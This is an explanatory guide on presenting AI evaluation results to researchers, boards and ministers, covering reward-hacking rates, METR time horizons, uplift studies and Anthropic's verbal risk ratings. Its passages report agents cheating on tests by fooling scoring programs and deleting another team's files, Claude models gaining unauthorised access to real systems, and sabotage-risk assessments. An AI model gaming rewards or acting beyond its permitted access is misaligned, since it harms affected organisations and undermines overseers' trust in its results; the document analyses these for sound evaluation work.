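A result of zero failures still needs an interval. If an agent has a failure rate of *p* and takes *n* independent tests, its chance of passing them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for *p* is the rate at which the agent would still have a 5% chance of a perfect record. For large *n*, this limit is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

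An agent that fails none of 300 tests could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, it would fail 10,000 times if the company's customers used it a million times. To bring the upper limit on the rate down to 1 in 100,000, evaluators would need about 300,000 independent tests without a failure, which is more than most could run for a long task.

Because 10,000 is an upper limit and the real number could be zero, "we expect 10,000 failures" would be an exaggeration. "Our tests can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100" is accurate, and a board can compare that rate with the one it would accept.

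The runs also have to be independent. If the 300 runs came from 30 scenarios with ten runs each, and *r* were 0.3, they would give about as much information as 81 independent runs, and the limit would rise to 3.7%. An analyst can't estimate *r* from a test in which every run had the same result, so she has to use a value from similar tests and tell the reader she did.

The rule is too crude for very small samples. It gives 60% for Hoang's five chess games without cheating, while the exact calculation gives 45%. Astra had cheated 20 times out of 20 without the definition, so five games are still enough to show that it mattered, but far too few to show that a better definition stops the cheating altogether.

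### The same finding for three readers

The versions below still use the assumed 40 runs per scenario and correlation of 0.3. A real report would use Gray Swan's own figures.

A researcher could read:

> Across 25 scenarios with 40 runs each, the mean reward hacking rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra (95% interval 0.1–6.1%), 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 (1.5–11.0%) and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (52–73%). These are Wilson intervals based on an effective sample size of 79, which assumes a correlation of *r* = 0.3 between runs of the same scenario.

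This version leaves out what counted as cheating, which a researcher can look up, and what anyone should do about it. None of the three versions shows how serious the cheating was, because a rate counts deleting another team's file the same as a trick that harms nobody.

The directors who set the limit of 60 could read:

> In tests covering 25 situations, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 41 of every 1,000 runs. Cheating included fooling the scoring program and deleting files that another team needed. On similar tasks the true figure could be from 15 to 110, so we can't tell whether it is below your limit of 60. Testing more situations would narrow this range more than repeating the same 25. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 8 of every 1,000 runs, but its true figure could also be just above your limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 628 of every 1,000 and is clearly over the limit.

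The correlation, the Wilson formula and the effective sample are in the appendix. The directors don't need them, because the range already takes them into account. But the directors also don't see the result for each situation, and they should ask for it if they might allow the agent to do some tasks and not others.

A minister who is deciding whether developers should have to publish independent tests of their agents could read:

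> Some AI agents cheat in more than 600 of every 1,000 test runs, and others in fewer than 50. Buyers can't see this difference without testing. These figures come from a private company that paid for the tests itself but also sells tests to AI developers. The figures don't show how often agents cheat in everyday use.

This version leaves out the models' names and all the intervals. The gap between the best and worst agents is larger than any plausible uncertainty in the results, so the omissions shouldn't affect her decision about a law. If her department were choosing an agent for its own staff, she would need the directors' version.

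## Explaining what a test score means in practice

A minister can picture an agent that cheats in 600 of every 1,000 runs, but many scores have no such everyday meaning. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology benchmark, and a minister could know the score's exact uncertainty interval without knowing whether the model would help anyone make a weapon.

In *Are Metrics Enough?* (2022), Suh, Appleby and colleagues found the same difficulty inside one pharmaceutical company. They interviewed seven data scientists, who built predictive models, and six specialists from departments such as finance and drug safety, who had to decide whether to use them. The data scientists' charts often confused the specialists, so the data scientists fell back on accuracy figures, but the specialists couldn't tell from these when a model might fail. Many of the specialists felt overwhelmed and stopped asking questions.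 When the researchers tried a presentation with annotated charts, specialists said they felt more comfortable asking questions and better able to judge the risks. The study was small and relied on participants' own accounts, but a presentation like this is easy to try.

### From the score to the consequence

Mythos 5.1 far outscored human experts on that benchmark, but at least four questions separate the result from any harm:

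1. **Is the test a valid measure?** CSET warns that a model can do well because its developer optimised it for the test, or because it saw the questions during training.
2. **Does the skill carry over to real work?** Someone who can answer questions about laboratory work may still be unable to do it.
3. **Who could use it?** An expert may already know what the model knows, a novice may be unable to follow it, and either might find the same facts online. The model's safeguards may also refuse to help.
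4. **What stands in the way?** A person with a good plan still needs materials, equipment and time, and has to get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies.

A benchmark score mainly provides evidence about the second question, and only if the answer to the first is yes. The author has to find evidence about the other two elsewhere, or admit that there is none.

An editor who puts a score of "0.58" into plain language can easily add a claim without noticing. "The model knows more virology than the experts" is clearer than the number, but it assumes that the test is valid. "The model gives anyone an expert's knowledge of virology" is also clearer, but it assumes as well that the skill carries over beyond the test and that anyone could use it.

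The missing step can also make a result sound too reassuring. On the DNA-screening test, for example, "the model failed for nine out of ten pathogens" is true, but an attacker might need only one. The result can also overstate the risk, because a design that passes a computer test may not work in a laboratory.

One way to find gaps in the argument from a test score to a real-world risk is to write it out with a "so" at every step: the model answers hard virology questions, so it understands laboratory work, so it could guide a novice, so more people could make a weapon. The report's author can then ask the evaluators what evidence they have for each step.

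### How METR turns scores into hours

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to put scores in a familiar unit. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it because it was unclear what benchmark results meant in the real world. The paper found that the best models of the time had a time horizon of around 110 minutes at a 50% success rate, and that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

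METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates the time a person needs for each task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions as the AI agents and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while an ordinary average would be 5. If a third person gives up after ten hours, METR leaves that time out. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

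An agent then attempts each task six times. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits a curve to the results:

success probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*b* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person and *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *b* shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen.

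Suppose *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 0.6. For a success rate of 80%, *b* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. The task therefore has to be shorter than 16 hours by a factor of 2^2.31, or about 5, so the 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours. The same curve gives these chances for other tasks:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
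|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 31% |

A slope of 0.6 is realistic. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compares METR's figures for GPT-5 with those of earlier models. The GPT-5 figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a slope of about 0.56.

A model with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks can still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could learn which tasks fall into which group would get far more use from the model than it would expect from the 50% figure.

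### How people misread the hours

In January, METR (2026) published a list of common misunderstandings of the measure, written by one of the researchers behind it. The sentences below apply the main misunderstandings, and one from another website, to a model with a 16-hour horizon.

- "The model can work unattended for 16 hours." The hours are a person's, and measure how hard the task is. An agent is usually several times faster when it succeeds.
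- "The model reliably completes 16-hour tasks." It fails half of them. Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, gives the 50% rate correctly and then describes the same tasks as work that AI can complete "reliably". METR notes that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% before automating them is worthwhile.
- "Sixteen hours is the longest task it can complete." Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the measure roughly this way before explaining the curve. In the table above, the model still completes almost a third of 40-hour tasks.
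- "The model can do two days of anyone's job." METR's tasks are mostly in software, and they are self-contained, with success that a computer can check.

The last mistake may be the most expensive for an employer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and computer use. Horizons often grew at similar rates, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. At that ratio, a 16-hour software horizon would correspond to about 10 to 24 minutes of screen-based work. Even for software, METR advises readers to picture a new hire or freelancer doing the tasks, since an employee who knows the company's code would finish many of them sooner.

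METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, although a hospital or a bank might want one. Measuring it would require about 300 varied tasks of each length, and if even 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would seem to have a 99% horizon of zero. Putting 99% into the formula gives about five minutes for the model above, but an author shouldn't print that figure, because there is too little evidence for that end of the curve.

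### Trouble with the strongest models

The measure worked best when models failed many of the tasks. As they improved, METR ran short of tasks hard enough to show where their limits were, and the uncertainty intervals became very wide:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
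| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR therefore stopped giving precise estimates above that length. A score of "at least 16 hours" partly reflects how few long tasks the test contains, though a minister could easily read it as describing only the model.

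With so few long tasks, the estimates also depend heavily on METR's choices. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although none of the models had changed. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting had lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. A board comparing this quarter's figure with last quarter's needs to know whether METR calculated both the same way.

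*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, is METR's update for the newest public models. The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relayed a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks of about a working week, and that the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. His headline leaves out the success rate and the kind of work, though the article mentions that AI still fails on judgement.

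According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A director who hears only "a working week" would probably expect an AI employee to manage both tasks.

### Whether to keep using it

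Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calls the time horizon the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. She works at METR, but her own forecasts are a fair example of the framework's value. In January she predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by early March she realized this was much too low. A minister could have followed both the forecast and the correction because they were in hours, but would have found points on a capabilities index hard to follow.

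The trend is also more robust than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised individual horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

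Critics doubt the data behind METR's graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its own peers. *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 was on tasks that take people one to four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. A company could have changed its model's place on the chart by training it on a few similar problems.

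Equal steps on the chart may not represent equal gains in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the trend less reliable, as well as the individual figures, because some doublings were easier to achieve than others.

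For a board, the most serious criticism is that METR-style horizons are much longer than those measured in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with figures from inside Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers tasks that researchers hand to coding agents. At 80% success, the METR-style figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. For the best model available in September, Naam's estimate was 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data.

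The gap is probably real, but its size is doubtful. The 26.7 hours are an extrapolation based on a different index, not a METR measurement. Some of the tasks researchers delegate may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Still, a director deciding how many engineers to hire should give more weight to what happens inside companies than to METR's chart.

The time horizon is therefore more useful to a minister who wants to know how fast AI is improving at software than to a director who wants to know whether a model can do a particular job. For Mythos Preview, an author could write: "On self-contained software tasks that take a skilled newcomer about 16 hours, the model should succeed about half the time. The evaluators had only five tasks that long, so the true figure could be anywhere from 8 to 55 hours." If the director needs a model that succeeds four times out of five,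 the author should lead with the 80% horizon.

### Comparing people with and without the model

Human uplift studies measure more directly than time horizons how much a model helps people. To estimate the time saved from a time horizon, METR would have to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, and checking the output.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours of working time to make the same piece of AI training code run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

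The statement "Fable 5 makes researchers 1.8 times faster" would leave out two limits of the result. The test compared people using Fable 5 with people using an older model, so it doesn't show how much faster they were than people with no AI. The task also had a clear numerical goal. METR has found Claude models especially strong on tasks of this kind, but researchers spend much of their time on work without such a goal.

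An uplift figure needs a comparison group that the report describes, and participants must be randomly assigned to use the model or not. Otherwise the better researchers may end up with the model. The author should also state the task, the kind of people who took part and, for misuse, what sort of help they got. CSET distinguishes help that makes an attack easier from help that makes it more destructive, and a regulator might respond to the two differently.

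### Comparing the model with a professional

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report in the same series, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI's definition is clear, but the word "intern" creates expectations beyond it. Most directors have met interns, and expect them to learn the job, ask when they are stuck and need less help by the end of the summer. The definition covers none of this and includes no success rate. Two months later, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The label and the figure can both be accurate, since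 the intern works under direction, but a director might budget very differently after hearing the figure.

A real employer's standard is a stricter comparison. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's capabilities index. Results from one employer's tasks don't establish how the models would do elsewhere, but another company could use the same method to test models on its own work.

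To compare a model honestly with a professional, a report has to say who the professional was, whether both had the same time and tools, and who judged their work. If a model is described as "as good as a junior lawyer", a board would want to know whether the model passed an exam or whether a partner in a law firm couldn't tell its contracts from a trainee's.

### Working out what a result costs

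Directors are used to thinking about costs, so price may be the easiest translation for them. The price of one attempt is misleading, however, when some attempts fail and staff have to check them all. A better figure is

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate.

Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs 16 hours for a task, so the task costs $1,600. An agent's attempt costs $200, an engineer spends two hours checking it, and half the attempts succeed. Each success then costs ($200 + $200) ÷ 0.5 = $800, half the cost of having the engineer do the task. If checking takes six hours, the cost per success rises to $1,600 and the company saves nothing.

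This calculation assumes that the checker catches every failure and that the agent will eventually succeed if the company keeps trying. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and a company could keep paying for attempts at those tasks indefinitely.

An average can also combine very different kinds of work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex programming tasks for running finished models. At the same $400 to make and check each attempt, a success would cost about $506 for the training-run checks and $1,600 for the programming tasks. Total costs can be large, since some researchers use up to $23,000 of agent time a day.

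Companies sometimes report the time saved instead of a test score. The Decoder quotes the security firm Palo Alto Networks, which found that three weeks of analysis with AI models matched a year of manual testing for security flaws. A director would need to know how many people each effort took, how much the computing cost, and whether "matched" means the same number of flaws or equally serious ones. Palo Alto Networks also sells security products, so it benefits if customers worry about what AI can find.

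The price of an attack matters to a regulator concerned about misuse because it limits who could pay. A government might be able to afford an attack that costs $5 million in computing, while a criminal working alone could afford one that costs $5,000. The author should date the estimate and state which skills and equipment it leaves out, because a low computing bill won't help someone who still needs a laboratory.

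## Using words such as "low" for levels of risk

An author can count failed runs or estimate the cost of an attack, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. For the gravest dangers, developers therefore usually give a verbal risk level, such as "low" or "unlikely", instead of a number. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August. A minister can tell from these ratings that Anthropic had become more worried, but not how high the risk was to begin with, how much it rose, or whether it is now above the level she would accept.

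### What "very low" and "low" meant

The wording goes back at least to October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk very low, but not fully negligible. The February rating was "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The risk had therefore already risen once while the rating stayed at "very low", and outsiders can't tell whether the April rise was smaller or larger than the one in August.

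Anthropic has explained little about what these words mean. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the closest thing to a definition, that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of contributing to a later catastrophe, but this does not define "significant".

In February, Anthropic was more exact about severity than about likelihood. It was concerned with sabotage that could greatly raise the chance of a global catastrophe, for example by half or more. It would consider such an impact "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed what they did, and "highly plausible" if models routinely worked with as little oversight as senior engineers. Anthropic gave no probability for either phrase. In August it added a section defining terms such as "misalignment" and "pervasive", but Mowshowitz, in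 *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought there was still no strict line between "very low", "low" and "medium".

The February summary also left out a distinction that its own table had made. In the table, Anthropic gave its four main risks three ratings, from "very low" for automated research to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new chemical and biological weapons. In the sentence below the table, it called all four "low". A director who read only that sentence would have thought in August that nothing had changed.

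The category also changed. In February, Anthropic counted harm from "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations as part of sabotage risk. Mowshowitz notes that the August category, now called misalignment in high-stakes settings, excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. So the rating went up even though the category seems to have become narrower, and a minister comparing only the two ratings would not know that the category had changed.

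### The argument behind the August rating

In August, Anthropic defined this risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned models, after allowing for whatever its safeguards prevent. As Mowshowitz sets out, the company divided misalignment into kinds and broke down the risk from each:

expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent.

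The formula requires numbers, but Anthropic argued for each part in words. For example, it judged that severe, unnoticed misalignment across a wide range of situations was "very unlikely" to exist in a model, and that the harm was "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it did.

To combine risk levels expressed in words, readers have to supply their own numbers. US intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for 5–20%. On that scale, if "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means that safeguards would prevent 50–70% of the harm, the expected harm is 1.5–10% of a full catastrophe, which few people would call very low. If "very unlikely" instead means 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is 0.03–0.05%. The highest of these figures is more than 300 times the lowest. Anthropic probably meant something closer to the second range, but its readers have to guess.

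Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" but the overall risk as "very low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so these ratings are inconsistent if the overall risk includes deliberate misalignment. Anthropic may have meant the overall rating to cover only accidental misalignment. If it had used numbers, it would have had to decide whether to include both kinds.

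Anthropic says it raised the rating because of recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", the company wrote, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. On July 30 Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

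AISI disclosed a further incident on August 4, ten days before the risk report came out. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. Anthropic set the August rating without an alignment assessment of those runs, which it was still planning in September. The Next Web reported that senior staff had argued on both sides of the change, citing Claude's review of the report, written at Anthropic's request.

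Raising a rating because of uncertainty may look like fudging, but it can be correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that when an argument yields a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is wrong may matter more than the result. Suppose a company's argument puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, but the chance is really 1 in 100 if the argument is wrong. If there is a 2% chance that it is wrong, the overall probability is

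0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.01 = about 0.0003, or 1 in 3,400.

If an incident raises that 2% to 10%, the overall probability becomes about 0.0011, or 1 in 900. The argument is the same, but the risk is almost four times higher. Mowshowitz likewise thought the uncertainty was enough to justify a rating of "low" even for someone who broadly accepted Anthropic's claims.

Anthropic also changed a rating from February, when it called the risk of people using its models to make known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It later learned that for eleven months its filters against biological misuse had not been running on the platforms where outside workers give feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations they reviewed, but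 the company now rates the February risk as "low". Better wording would not have prevented this error, since a percentage calculated without accounting for those platforms would also have been wrong.

### How the press and commentators read it

In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) described the sabotage risk as low but not negligible, although Anthropic had written "very low". The omission mattered because "very" was the only difference between the February and August ratings. Anthropic also left out "very" in its June system card, which it later had to correct.

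In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) correctly reported that the risk of the most serious harms was still low but not as low as before. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described two categories of risk, one for catastrophes and a "Threat Model 2" for smaller hazards. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) repeated this and applied the raised rating to the smaller hazards. In Anthropic's report, however, misalignment is the first threat model, and the harm it concerns is catastrophic. An official who relied on the trade press could have concluded that only a minor risk had increased.

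Mowshowitz thought "very low" would be misleading at best and was inclined to call the risk "medium". But he also considered a near-term catastrophe clearly unlikely. He and Anthropic may disagree about the odds, or only about what to call them.

### One phrase, many probabilities

Intelligence agencies had this problem long before AI companies did. In 1951, American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officials responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the analysts had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the sentence with him. Their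 answers ranged from 20% to 80%, so they had approved the same words while disagreeing about whether an attack was more likely than not.

Outside reviewers who endorse a company's rating could also have different odds in mind. METR (2026) agreed in March that the misalignment risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR also agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk had been "low". These agreements have some value, but METR's odds could still be ten times higher than Anthropic's.

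The best experiments on such words come from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its terms fixed meanings, such as more than 90% for "very likely" and less than 10% for "very unlikely". In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people what probabilities they thought sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. Their answers often fell outside the official ranges, even when they could consult the IPCC's table of definitions. Their views on climate change also affected how they read the words.

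Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, 2014). In 17 languages, readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the researchers printed the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", readers came closer to the intended meaning and distinguished the terms better. The pattern was much the same in all the countries.

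Where the numbers appear seems to matter a great deal. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the US intelligence scale on 924 people. The share of interpretations that matched the official meaning was 32% without numbers and 66% with the range in brackets after the word. Putting the ranges in a table that readers could click on, or in a box that appeared under the mouse, was not substantially better than giving no numbers. Bullock and colleagues also found that definitions helped little when readers had to hover over them. A developer that defines "low" on page 22 of a risk report should therefore expect few directors to benefit from the definition.

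These readers were members of the public, and a board that sees the same scale every quarter might learn it. Even then, a director may take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability when the sentence is about a biological weapon than when it is about a billing error. *Communicating Environmental Risks* (Harris and Corner, 2011) found that people assign a higher probability to the same phrase when the outcome is more severe.

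### The scales intelligence agencies use

Kent proposed assigning each term a range of probabilities, for example 75%, give or take 12 points, for "probable". American analysts now use a scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), and British analysts use the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA).

| US term (ICD 203) | US range | UK term (PHIA) | UK range |
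|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% or more |

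An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, which discourage analysts from arguing over a percentage point or two but mean that an estimate of 22% has no matching term.

Neither scale works well for AI catastrophes, because both are too coarse at the low probabilities AI developers need to distinguish. A 1 in 20 chance and a 1 in 10,000 chance are both "remote" on the British scale, although the first is 500 times as large. The American scale has no term for anything below 1%. Analysts forecasting a coup or an invasion rarely need such a term, but a minister would respond very differently to a 3% chance of a man-made pandemic than to a 0.01% chance.

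The scales also cover only likelihood, whereas Anthropic's "low" describes expected harm, which combines likelihood with severity. An unlikely event can therefore be a high risk. An author who borrows the intelligence terms should attach them to a specific event and period, such as "theft of the model in the next twelve months".

### Risk matrices

Many boards combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid whose cells each carry a rating or a colour. The simplest has four cells:

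| | Up to 100 deaths | More than 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **10% chance or more** | Medium | High |
| **Less than 10% chance** | Low | Medium |

Suppose one hazard has a 9% chance of killing 10,000 people, and another has an 11% chance of killing 101. The first is "medium" and the second is "high", so a board with money for one safeguard would spend it on the second. The expected losses are

0.09 × 10,000 = 900 deaths and 0.11 × 101 = about 11 deaths.

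The matrix ranks the hazard with about 81 times the expected loss second. The board would probably be even more worried about that hazard if it especially wanted to avoid mass deaths.

Louis Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such reversals follow from how the grids work. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. Matrices do worst when the more severe hazards are also the less likely ones, and Cox showed that a board could then make worse decisions than by choosing at random. The dangers in an AI risk report mostly follow that pattern, with frequent small failures and improbable disasters.

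Better cut-offs can limit ranking errors. If every row and column covers a factor of ten, and the rating rises by one step per row or column, a hazard's expected loss is always less than ten times that of a hazard rated one step higher. But the top category of severity usually has no upper limit. In the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023), the highest category for deaths covers anything above 1,000, and the lowest category of likelihood covers anything under 0.2%. On deaths alone, a 0.1% chance of killing 1,001 people would share a cell with a 0.01% chance of killing a billion, although the expected losses are about 1 death and 100,000 deaths.

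Matrices remain popular because a director can see forty risks on one page, and managers who have to place a hazard on the grid must at least discuss how bad it could be. An author can keep the grid as an index if each entry also shows the estimated likelihood and severity behind its position. If nobody has those estimates, the cell's colour has no better basis than the word "low".

### Whether numbers claim too much

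Some of Kent's colleagues resisted his scale because they thought a writer could convey only a general sense of the odds. Their objection is much stronger for AI. Analysts in 1951 had seen invasions before, but no one has seen an AI catastrophe or knows how often companies with similar safeguards have one. If Anthropic printed a risk of "0.3%", the figure would look like a measurement. Officials might put it into a cost-benefit calculation and forget that it began as several people's guesses. A company could also use a small, precise number to make a weak argument look scientific.

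A company that calls a risk "low" and carries on has still judged that the risk is below some level it can accept. Leaving out the number makes that judgement harder to challenge. Nobody could show that the August rating was wrong by a factor of ten, because the rating would fit almost any small probability. The Next Web wrote that Anthropic had raised "the number", though the rating contained none, which suggests that readers think in quantities even when the author doesn't supply them.

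Some evidence suggests that people's numerical judgements contain information that is lost when they are replaced with words. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) examined nearly 900,000 geopolitical forecasts. Rounding the forecasts to a few broad categories, like those in the table above, made them less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. But those forecasters predicted events that resolved fairly soon, so they could learn from their mistakes. No one gets that kind of practice with catastrophes, and the study can't show that a developer's staff could tell a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 3,000 one.

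A wide range is easier to defend than a single figure. "Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" is very imprecise, but it still rules out many of the probabilities that "low" could mean. The author can also show where the range came from. If staff disagree, as they did at Anthropic, the author could tell the board, for example, that six of nine specialists put the risk below 1 in 1,000 and one put it at 1 in 50. Nine colleagues with the same evidence are not a random sample, so the author shouldn't present the spread of their estimates as a statistical interval.

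### Choosing a wording

The directors in an earlier example should release a model now only if the chance of a costly safeguard failure is below 2%. Suppose most of the company's specialists estimate the chance at about 0.5%, with individual estimates ranging from 0.1% to 3%. Directors who read "the risk is low" could not tell whether the chance is below 2%. The author has at least four alternatives to that phrase.

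A report can give a word with a range, for example, "A failure in the next year is very unlikely (0.1–3%, with most estimates near 0.5%). The top of this range is above your limit of 2%." This format has the best experimental support and should be the default whenever anyone is willing to estimate. Its main weakness is that directors may remember the word and forget the range, so some writers will prefer to drop the word.

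An author can state confidence separately from the level of risk, as in "We have little confidence in this estimate, because our monitoring missed two incidents last month." ICD 203 forbids analysts from combining a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, since readers confuse the two. In August, Anthropic could have kept "very low" and added that it was less confident than in February. A trustee would then have known that the support for the rating had weakened, and might have asked for an external review. But someone who skipped the second sentence would have missed the warning. Raising the rating guards against that. An author could also raise the rating, state the confidence separately, and give the reason for the change.

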